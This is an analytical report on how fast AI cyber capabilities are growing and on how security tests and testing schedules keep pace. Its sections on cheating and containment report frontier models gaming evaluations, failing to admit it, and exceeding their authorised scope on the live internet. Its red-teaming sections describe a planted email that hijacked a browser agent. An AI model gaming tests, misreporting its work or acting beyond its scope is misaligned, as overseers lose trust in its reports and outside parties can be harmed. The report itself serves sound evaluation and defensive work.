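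The first explanation has some merit. When a vendor finds a flaw in its own code, the flaw and its fix usually become public together, so attackers get an n-day instead of a zero-day. A surge made up largely of such flaws is less dangerous than the same number of zero-days. But attackers can still attack systems that haven't installed the fix. If a typical organisation takes 43 days to patch and attackers often need less than a week to exploit a flaw, vendors' discovery of their own flaws can't be what is holding attackers back.

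A shortage of flaws isn't holding attackers back. They were using fewer than 3% of new flaws even before the surge in disclosures, and an attacker who needs one way into a company gains little from another thousand. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that attacks on newly disclosed severe flaws had already doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146, before the number of disclosures rose sharply. Exploitation evidently depends on more than the number of known flaws, such as how many skilled attackers there are and how well stolen access pays.

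Agents could ease the shortage of people skilled enough to write exploits. In demonstrations, Claude Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours, and the open-weight GLM 5.3 built attacks on six Firefox releases using information that was public when each release came out. Attackers have also started to experiment with AI. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to an AI model to analyse vulnerabilities and check exploits. Still, Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents.

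Some attacks may well go undetected. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real flaws and monitors who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, it saw attacks on 61 of the flaws it added to its list. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61, and the flat 2-to-5-day median depends on CISA's list, the best-known official one.

The median is also a poor way to detect the change people fear. It is already so low that a fall from three days to three hours might be hard to see, especially as it includes the time CISA takes to confirm an attack. And if agents let attackers exploit n-days they would previously have ignored, many of those extra attacks might come two or three weeks after disclosure, which would raise the median even though there were more attacks.

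The number of exploited flaws is more informative and supports the second explanation, although attackers may have begun to scale up in the second half of 2026. The flat median covers only records published up to mid-July, before most of the increase. According to Clubic, VulnCheck has measured a shorter delay since the summer than the 80 days it reported for the first half of the year. In one case, VulnCheck's decoys recorded an attack on a supermarket refrigeration controller 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US vulnerability database.

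## How long security evaluations stay informative

Unlike exploitation records, which cover only past attacks, security evaluations can show what a new model could do before anyone uses it in an attack. But they can saturate quickly. Between April and December 2026, AI models solved three of AISI's cyber ranges, including one that AISI had expected no model released that year to solve.

### How to calculate a time horizon

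*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced time horizons. The paper comes from METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long humans typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. On the paper's software tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

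To calculate a horizon, an evaluator estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and runs the model on all the tasks. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so the evaluator fits a falling curve to the success rates and finds the task length where the curve crosses a chosen success rate. A model that solves 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of one hour at 80% success and four hours at 50%. The evaluator repeats this for the best model at each date and fits an exponential curve to the horizons to find the doubling time. AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber suite, which has 95 tasks at four difficulty levels, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

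An agent's time horizon depends on which people the evaluator times. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) took its human times from a public hacking competition in March 2025, in which 3,994 teams solved at least one challenge. AI agents could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. If the evaluator had timed faster people, the same agents would have had a shorter horizon. But if an evaluator uses similar people throughout, their speed changes every model's horizon by about the same factor and doesn't affect the doubling time.

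### How fast horizons are growing

AISI's estimated doubling time for its cyber tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and in May AISI couldn't yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Others have found similar rates. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, used the same method with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. AISI calculated from METR's results that horizons on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. These estimates are not fully independent because they cover many of the same models, but the tasks and human timings differ,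 so their close agreement is reassuring.

AISI's estimate that time horizons double every 4.7 months doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Errors in task lengths are a bigger concern, because AISI has few human timings for its six longest tasks. For example, suppose the best model's time horizon appears to grow from one hour to eight in 14 months, which is three doublings, or one every 4.7 months. If experts would need only four hours for the tasks rated at eight, the horizon doubled only twice, or once every seven months.

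The newest models have also reached the top of the scale. Within AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview solved all six long tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. When a model rarely fails on the longest tasks, evaluators can't tell how much longer a task would have to be before the model fails. METR (2026) expects many benchmarks based on human performance to lose their usefulness this way as models get very good.

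### Three ranges in eight months

AISI's cyber ranges give a more direct record of how long tests stay informative. In March 2026, AISI published results for seven models on two ranges, Cooling Tower and The Last Ones, which it estimates takes a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models had completed either range. A month later, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

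Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on the systems that run industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the failure was poor evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. In April, AISI warned that undefended ranges like these would soon be so easy that they could no longer be used to distinguish between the best models. By May, it had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

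Zero Energy was meant to be much harder, partly because AISI didn't deliberately leave a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The table combines run counts from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* with times and costs from Help Net Security.

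| Model | Successful runs, out of those completed | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. AISI had been raising its forecasts throughout 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

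Several conditions made the test easier than an attack on a well-run company would be. The machines had automatic protection, but no security team was watching the network, and 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do with the models.

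The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login. So the result is good evidence that the models could take over the network from a foothold inside it, but much weaker evidence that they could have got in. AISI plans to test starts from inside and outside the network separately. With the router fixed, the version that starts outside may be harder and stay informative for longer.

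A solved range can still be useful. Success rates no longer separate the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 61% lower. Zero Energy can also measure weaker models. In July, AISI found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, so a range can stay informative about them for months after the best closed models have solved it.

### A rough calculation of useful life

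Because evaluators need time to build a test, models have already improved by the time it is ready. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *T* be the time a human expert needs for the test, *H* the best model's current horizon and *D* the doubling time in months. The number of months until the horizon reaches the length of the test is

$$L = D \times \log_2\left(\frac{T}{H}\right)$$

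Models reach a test four times as long as their current horizon after that horizon doubles twice. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, this takes 9.4 months. If the test takes five months to build, as Zero Energy did, it is useful for only 4.4 months. At a doubling time of 2.5 months, models catch up just as the test is ready.

| Doubling time | Total life of a test four times beyond the horizon | Life left after a five-month build | Length needed for a year of use after the build |
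|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 months | 11 months | 4.4 times the horizon |
| 5.7 months | 11.4 months | 6.4 months | 7.9 times |
| 4.7 months | 9.4 months | 4.4 months | 12 times |
| 2.5 months | 5 months | None | 111 times |

These figures are illustrative, and AISI doesn't use this formula to predict how long its ranges will last. They show why making tests longer helps less as progress speeds up. If the current horizon is one hour, the last row requires a task that would take an expert nearly three working weeks. Evaluators would also have to time experts on it or rely on estimates, which are already a weak point for AISI's 12-hour tasks.

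A very long test may also be uninformative at first, because if every model scores zero, the evaluator learns only that none has succeeded yet. Giving credit for partial progress helps, as it did on The Last Ones, but only if the test's builders know which steps lead to the goal. Those steps are harder to identify on a range like Zero Energy, where the models had to find their own route.

The formula also assumes smooth progress, but progress comes in steps, with each new model. On Zero Energy, the success rate went from 0% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra. A test can therefore stop being informative after a single release, or stay informative longer than expected if the next few models improve mainly at something else.

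Human time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI models, and vice versa. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A test could stay informative for longer than its human completion time suggests if it is hard for some other reason, as FrontierCyber's unsolved challenges on real products may be. An active defender could also keep a test informative for longer by ending an attack early, even if the attack took no longer to carry out.

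### How token budgets change the answer

The formula can give badly wrong results if the horizon comes from tests with a small token budget. AISI reports that in mid-2026, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimated frontier horizon, at 80% success, from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase equals about 13 months of progress at a 4.7-month doubling time. The Decoder describes a similar effect in Lyptus's tests, where five times as many tokens raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At Lyptus's rate, that equals about ten months of progress.

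The Last Ones, a 20-hour range, provides a rough check on which horizon to use. The formula predicts that the range will last almost 16 months with a two-hour horizon and about two and a half months with a 14-hour horizon. By then a model had finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, so the 14-hour horizon, which came from the higher budget, gave a much closer prediction. The two-hour horizon may be too low for the strongest model, because Mythos Preview had perfect results on the longest tasks within the same token limit. But no model AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so anyone testing with 2.5 million would have thought the range was still unbeaten.

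Larger token budgets also shorten the doubling time, because newer models make better use of them. For models released over the previous year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the low-budget doubling time is 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would double every 2.9 months. A test set at four times the current horizon would then stay informative for 5.9 months, and a five-month build would use up nearly all of that. This estimate is approximate because it combines figures from different sets of models, but it makes the 2.5-month row in the table more plausible.

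Evaluators can check whether a token budget is large enough by raising it and seeing whether scores still improve. AISI and Irregular did this with models released up to November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, much as each doubling of the number of fuzzing machines uncovers about the same number of additional bugs.

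Irregular suggests choosing the token budget for each attempt by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget is very small, because almost every attempt runs out of tokens. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is economical for testing, but it isn't necessarily the right one for finding the limit of a model's ability, since an attacker may be willing to pay more for a valuable target.

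Individual runs are still fairly cheap. At 50 million tokens, AISI's average run cost around $10 and none reached $60. Longer tests will cost more because the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. AISI estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens and a week-long one takes billions. At the per-token price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a billion tokens would cost about $2,300, and ten such attempts would cost $23,000. Many evaluators could afford that for one model, but probably not for every task, model and budget they want to compare.

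### New versions of the same model

An evaluation can go out of date within weeks, even if no rival releases anything, because a developer can improve a model without changing its name. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and the newer one did better on both ranges. It succeeded in six of ten attempts on The Last Ones, compared with three of ten for the earlier version. That difference could easily be chance, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. Anyone relying on the April evaluation would still have thought Cooling Tower was out of reach.

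### Cheating

A model can also appear to have solved a test when it has cheated. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a task's goal that is outside the task's scope or breaks its rules. Examples include searching the internet for the solution, attacking a system that isn't the target and probing the scoring software for the answer. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for this behaviour attempted it at least some of the time.

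The rate of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These rates include failed attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. The rates are minimums, because AISI used a language model to find the attempts and it may have missed some. AISI staff read the run records before publishing results, and as far as AISI knows, no undetected cheating has inflated its published scores.

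Detecting cheating is not enough to produce a correct score. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs but cheats in 10 of those 50. Counting the 10 as failures gives a success rate of 40%, while leaving them out gives 40 out of 90, or 44%. The 40% figure may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks fairly if it had kept trying, and the 44% figure may be too high if models tend to cheat on tasks they can't solve. Rerunning the tasks with that way of cheating blocked would give a better estimate but take more time.

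When AISI asked models about their cheating, they did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. People therefore have to check long records of each run, which delays results. In the worst case, cheating can make an evaluation unusable, and AISI says it significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

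### Containment

During 2026 some agents also acted outside their test environments. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In July, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI cyber challenge, targeting real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

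AISI responded with tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action while a test is running, and checks that each task can be solved in the way its designers intended. The checks address a cause of the incident, since an error in some runs had made the task appear impossible to finish within its scope. In August, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer at the NCSC, said detecting such incidents afterwards would not be enough and called for real-time oversight.

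These precautions add to the time and cost of testing. The five months AISI spent on Zero Energy included securing it as well as designing and building it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. In the earlier example with a 4.7-month doubling time, one more month of preparation would cut the test's remaining life from 4.4 months to 3.4. Reusing one secure environment for several tests could reduce the time and cost per test, although stronger models may need stronger containment.

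Containment can also change what a test measures. AISI ran Zero Energy offline, which stopped the models from looking up answers or reaching outsiders. Real attackers can normally go online and download tools, so the offline result may understate what the models could do. It is also hard to check that a task is solvable when the designers have not planted a route to the goal. Before GPT-6 Astra succeeded, a failure on Zero Energy could have meant either that the model was too weak or that the range was impossible.

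It is unclear whether newer models will need less containment. OpenAI tested whether models exceed their assigned scope when a task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models in separate simulations. A model that stays within scope in its developer's test may still exceed it in another evaluator's, so evaluators have good reason to keep the extra controls.

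## How testing programmes set and change their schedules

A security programme can run tests on set dates, after particular events, or continuously, and many programmes combine these. So far, faster vulnerability discovery has changed what regulators ask for between tests more than it has changed the official minimum intervals.

### Testing by the calendar

Companies that handle payment cards follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS). Under the current version, 4.0.1, they must run a penetration test from inside their network at least once every 12 months and after any significant change to their infrastructure or applications, according to WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*. The same rule applies to tests from outside the network. Service providers that isolate card data from other networks must test that isolation every six months, according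 to *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025) by PCI SSC, the council that governs the standard.

The standard also offers a "customized approach" with no fixed interval, under which a company tests "as frequently as needed to address evolving and new attacks and threats". A company that follows this approach closely would already be testing more often than it did in 2024. But a company that follows the ordinary rule can comply with an 11-month-old test, even if attackers have learned new techniques since then. PCI SSC started work on the next version in June 2026 and invited comments on AI, but its *Request for Comments PCI Data Security Standard PCI DSS v4.0.1* doesn't propose a new interval.

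The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to test critical systems at least once a year, and also after larger changes, upgrades or incidents, according to *DORA*, a summary by Austria's financial regulator, the FMA. The most important firms must also undergo threat-led penetration tests (TLPT), in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target that firm. Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires at least one such test every three years, though a supervisor can ask a firm to test more or less often. These tests are slow because they run on live systems. *DORA TLPT*, a guide to the rules, gives at least 12 weeks for the active phase and another four for the testers' report.

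A three-year interval between tests is very long if models' time horizons on cyber tasks double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026. If that rate continued, horizons would grow almost sixfold between yearly tests and about 200-fold between three-yearly ones. The 200-fold figure is not a forecast, and a longer time horizon doesn't raise the risk to a bank in proportion. But a firm can no longer assume that the attackers it faces now resemble the ones its testers imitated three years ago.

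European supervisors have responded within the existing rules. The European Supervisory Authorities' *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) describes DORA's requirements as still highly relevant and encourages firms to act because flaws now take less time to find and exploit. The authorities want firms to identify vulnerabilities faster, add AI tools to their red-team exercises and replace periodic monitoring with continuous surveillance, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). Surveillance can catch an attack in progress, but a firm still needs a test to learn whether a new technique would get past its defences. In its *Letter on AI enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the European Central Bank gave the banks it supervises until 31 October to submit action plans.

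### Testing after a change

Developers of AI models tie their testing more to events, because a new model may have abilities that the previous one lacked. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. In the version published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models agree to carry out a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations at trigger points they set in advance, such as a stage of training or an amount of computing power. They also agree to a calendar limit, updating the report on their most capable model at least every six months, with some exceptions.

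Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 had a similar backstop. It required a new full assessment once a model had four times the effective training compute of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods had accumulated. The six-month limit was useful because many small improvements can add up to a large one without any single change seeming important enough to trigger a test. Anthropic has since revised the policy.

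A bigger gap is that most of these triggers depend on changes to the defender's own system. If someone releases a model that is much better at attacking, the ordinary PCI rule doesn't require a shop whose payment software hasn't changed to retest before its yearly date. But a jump in ability like GPT-6 Astra's on Zero Energy should prompt defenders to retest. Programmes could add outside events to their triggers, such as a new model beating a range that earlier ones had failed, or someone discovering a new class of attack on a similar product.

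### Testing all the time

OpenAI's browser, Atlas, includes an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an automated attacker that searches for ways to hijack this agent. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, so it learned from its own successes and failures. The attacker can send a draft attack to a simulator, read a full record of how the agent would reason and act, and revise the draft before trying it for real. OpenAI hides these reasoning records from outsiders, which should help its attacker find weaknesses before they do.

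In December 2025 OpenAI updated Atlas with a retrained model and stronger safeguards because this search had found a new class of prompt injection. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in external reports.

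OpenAI doesn't say how long it took to get from discovery to update, or how often the new model resists these attacks, so its account is good evidence that the process has led to a fix but weak evidence of how fast the process is. The search is continuous, but users get the protection in separate updates that OpenAI has to train and test. Later results suggest a fairly quick pace. Wallace and colleagues report that on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection, where the attacker writes in the chat itself, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

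### From a new technique to a regression test

Suppose a red-teaming programme for an AI email assistant receives a report of a new technique, in which an email contains text that imitates the assistant's earlier reasoning. GPT-Red, OpenAI's later automated attacker, found a technique like this.

A reviewer begins by reproducing the attack, which takes more than one replay because a model can respond differently each time. A reviewer who allowed only five tries would reject about 17% of attacks that work 30% of the time. The reviewer also checks that the attack is realistic. Wallace and colleagues let GPT-Red edit only the text that an outsider could plausibly control, and gave it no reward for invalid attacks.

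The programme then checks whether it already has the technique on file. *Demystifying AI Exploits*, a guide from the security firm Mandiant (Czarniak, 2026), recommends converting findings from every tool into one format before removing duplicates. This suits software flaws, which a programme can match by file and version number. Attacks on models are harder to match, because two prompts with no words in common may use the same technique. The best sign of a shared technique is that one fix stops both prompts, but a programme may not learn this until it has the fix.

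Next, the programme turns the single attack into a family of tests. Wallace and colleagues made many of their tests by taking ordinary tasks and letting the attacker edit one part, such as an email, a calendar entry, a web page or a file. If the programme tries the new technique in those four places with five different goals, it has 20 tests. It should keep some out of training, because a model trained on all 20 could learn to recognise their wording and remain vulnerable to the technique.

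The programme runs the tests on every version still in use, since older versions may need the fix most. When Wallace and colleagues replayed GPT-Red's attacks on earlier GPT-5 models, the attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against some of those models as against later ones. The tests should also include the product's normal safeguards. One of OpenAI's exercises left these out, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that it overstates how often a real attacker would succeed.

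The fix could be a retrained model, a new instruction to the model or better monitoring, and OpenAI uses records of successful attacks to improve all three. After the fix, the programme runs the tests it set aside. It also checks that the assistant still does its ordinary work, because an assistant that refused to read email would pass every injection test.

Finally, the programme keeps a few tests from the family as regression tests and runs them on each later release. Once every version passes them, they no longer measure progress, so the programme needs only enough to detect the weakness if it comes back.

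### The queue for human review

Software can do much of this work, but a person usually has to confirm that a report is real and decide what to do about it. Suppose the programme receives 10 reports a week and deals with all of them. Its contributors then start using agents, and reports rise to 100 a week, but the reviewers can confirm only 40. If each confirmed report leads to an update, updates rise fourfold while reports rise tenfold. The queue grows by 60 reports a week, reaching 780 after 13 weeks. Clearing it would take another 19.5 weeks even if no new reports arrived.

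The rise in updates could be much smaller, because this calculation treats every report as real. The curl project had confirmed only 24% of the reports it had decided on from Anthropic's scanning service. If 9 of the original 10 reports were real but only 24% of the new ones are, reviewers who check 40 a week would find 9.6 real ones, so ten times as many reports would lead to hardly any more fixes.

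A programme in this position could greatly slow the growth of its queue by removing duplicate reports automatically. If software removes 50 of the 100 weekly reports, the queue grows by only 10 a week and reaches 130 after 13 weeks. If it removes 60, the queue stops growing. Renewing the tests more often would not help, because the new tests would come from the same confirmed reports.

Czarniak warns that reviewing every AI-generated alert by hand would quickly exhaust security teams, and advises them to reserve intensive agent searches for important code where a program can confirm the result. This approach suits memory flaws but not the web shop's exposed invoices, because someone has to know which customers should see which invoices. An agent may also crash an unrelated process by accident and report that as a success.

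Reviewers don't have to take reports in the order they arrive, either. Czarniak suggests ranking flaws by a weighted score, with weights that each organisation adjusts to suit itself:

$$\text{score} = 0.2\,S_{\text{vuln}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{asset}} + 0.4\,S_{\text{threat}}$$

Each *S* runs from 0 to 100. The first is the flaw's standard severity rating multiplied by ten, the second measures how exposed and sensitive the machine is, and the third measures how likely an attack is. A flaw with a severity of 9.8 that is very hard to exploit, on an internal machine with no sensitive data, gets 98, 25 and 25, for a score of 39.6. A flaw with a severity of 6.5 that attackers are already using against a public server that holds customer data gets 65, 100 and 100, for a score of 93, so it should go first.

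This kind of ranking may become less useful as agents improve. Czarniak gives a threat score of 75 to any flaw that has a public proof of concept or belongs to a class that AI agents can easily exploit. If most flaws come to meet either condition, the threat score will do little to distinguish them, and reviewers will have to rely more on how exposed each machine is.

### Automated attack search as a minimum

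*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should have to withstand an automated attack search before anyone believes claims about its strength. There is strong evidence for requiring some kind of adaptive attack, because fixed attacks have repeatedly made weak defences look good. An automated search is also easier to repeat than a human one.

A basic search needs only modest computing power. The final *Claudini* tests against OpenAI's safeguard model used $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per attack. A graphics processor that performs 300 trillion useful operations a second would take about 17 minutes per attack, or 11 hours for all 40 test queries. A university group could run this, but would also need people to check that the agent hadn't exploited the scoring. Training an attacker like GPT-Red takes far more computing power, and a minimum at that level would exclude nearly everyone except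 the largest developers.

The *Claudini* search needs a model's weights, so for closed models the requirement would have to either allow a weaker search through ordinary requests or have the developer run the search.

The strength of "an automated attack search" also depends on which agent runs it. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, GPT-5.5's best method succeeded 92% of the time, while the best methods from Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 succeeded every time. On the task of forcing random tokens, GLM-5.1's best method did worse than the best tuned method that people had published. A developer could therefore satisfy the requirement by choosing a weak agent. To prevent this, the rule would have to name the agent, its starting library and its computing budget, and someone would have to update all three as agents improve.

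Those updates would make scores from different years hard to compare. The following made-up success rates show the problem:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attacker | 40% | 10% |
| This year's attacker | 70% | 30% |

If each model faces only the newest attacker at the time of its release, the published rates are 40% and 30%, which understates how much the defence improved against both attackers. To measure that large improvement, the evaluator has to keep the old model and the old attacker and test all four combinations. Wallace and colleagues did this with saved versions from a training run and found that later attackers were generally better against every version of the defender. Outside evaluators can do the same only while a developer keeps its old models available.

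A defence may also learn to resist only one attacker's habits. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a defender that didn't change, the attacker got better against that defender but did worse against others. A defence built from such attacks would probably have gaps.

OpenAI's results show why the choice of attacks matters. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. To test it on less familiar material, Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept whole datasets, and all agentic coding tasks, out of training. The model resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of the difference is due to the especially hard attacks they chose and to grading errors, which keep even a perfect model below 100%. The results of these tests are still the better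 guide to how the model would cope with an attack nobody has trained it on.

It therefore makes sense to require that a defence withstand an automated search before believing that it works, but such a search is a poor replacement for all other tests. *Claudini* suggests treating some benchmarks as research environments, because agents that can optimise directly against a test will saturate it and produce new attacks along the way. Those attacks may be more useful than the score. OpenAI plans to keep using human and outside red-teamers alongside GPT-Red.

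### Combining fixed, hidden and fresh tests

A programme can keep some comparability by running a fixed core of tests, a hidden set that changes regularly and a fresh search for attacks. Results from the fixed core are comparable from year to year, and the core is well suited to regression tests, but developers and models will become familiar with it.

Replacing hidden tests can change how difficult the set is. Suppose a programme replaces its 100 hidden tests every six months and runs the current model on both sets before the switch. The model solves 60% of the old tests and 45% of the new ones, so the new tests are harder. The next model solves 55% of the new tests. That looks like a decline from the 60% published six months earlier, but the newer model scored 10 points higher than the older one on the same tests. With only 100 tests, a 10-point gap could be due to chance, so programmes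 shouldn't base decisions on small differences.

Keeping a test secret also becomes less effective as the test is reused. If a developer gets a score after every small change and keeps the changes that raise it, the model can become fitted to tests that nobody at the company has read. Limiting the number of attempts slows this. Running a hidden test on a developer's servers also reveals the prompts to the developer, unless the evaluator has a private copy of the model or an agreement that the company won't keep the prompts.

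If a defence stops all 100 independent attacks in the hidden set, it could still let through up to about 3% of similar attacks, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result is also weak evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who studies it, so the programme also needs a fresh search for attacks. The search should have a fixed budget and run more than once, because two runs can find very different attacks, as they did in the *Claudini* experiments.

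Attacks can then move through the programme as they age. The best attacks from a search join the hidden set for the next release, and a few of them enter the fixed core when they leave the hidden set. The programme can run the core on every version, since that takes few resources, and the hidden set on each release candidate. It can reserve the full search for major releases and for when a much stronger attacking model appears. Reviewers then examine new attacks in a few planned batches, which suits a team that can confirm only 40 reports a week.

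OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-5.6 already had most of these parts. It included fixed attacks people wrote for a competition, scenarios OpenAI had kept out of training, and new attacks by GPT-Red on each model since GPT-5.3. No direct evidence yet shows that such a mix predicts real attacks better than a simpler design. OpenAI also built the attacker, trained the defender against it and chose the tests, so outsiders have good reason to want someone else to run at least one of the tests.

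### Assessors inside the laboratory

PCI DSS lets a company use its own staff for penetration tests if they are qualified and organisationally independent. AI developers have recently gone further by bringing in outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

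Embedding an assessor with the developer could shorten the testing schedule considerably. An outside evaluator who gets a finished model shortly before release has to plan, run and check every test in the time left. An embedded assessor can prepare tests on earlier versions and repeat them as soon as the developer changes something. The assessor could also hold the hidden tests and check whether a new attack search had the budget that the developer reported.

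Embedding a few people doesn't remove the shortage of reviewers, though. Six assessors may be able to choose the most important questions, but they can't read every record from thousands of agent runs. They also depend on the company for access, which could make them reluctant to publish harsh findings. If their report is delayed, it may describe a model the company has already replaced. The arrangements are too new for anyone to know whether these problems outweigh the benefits.

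### Fixing flaws within hours

Better test schedules help only if someone acts on the results. After AISI's results on Zero Energy, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes every organisation's risk calculation. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Haigh advised organisations to find and deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days".

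Haigh accepted that the range results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but thought the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. Haigh also said that only the urgency of the advice was new.

Haigh's target of hours is far from current practice. Organisations in Verizon's 2026 data took a median of 43 days to patch. A threat-led test under DORA takes at least 16 weeks from the start of active testing to the testers' report, so a flaw found in the first week could appear in the report 15 weeks later. To meet Haigh's target, firms would need testers to pass on serious flaws as soon as they find them.

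A team with 780 reports waiting cannot fix everything within hours, so the target is realistic only for flaws near the top of the list. Haigh's remaining advice may help more with the others. An organisation can take a service off the public internet faster than it can test a patch, and it can disconnect old systems that it cannot patch or monitor. Similarly, AI developers can often add a filter or a monitoring rule while they retrain the model, although attackers may soon find a way round it.

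### Slowing releases instead

Testers would also have more time if developers built and released models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

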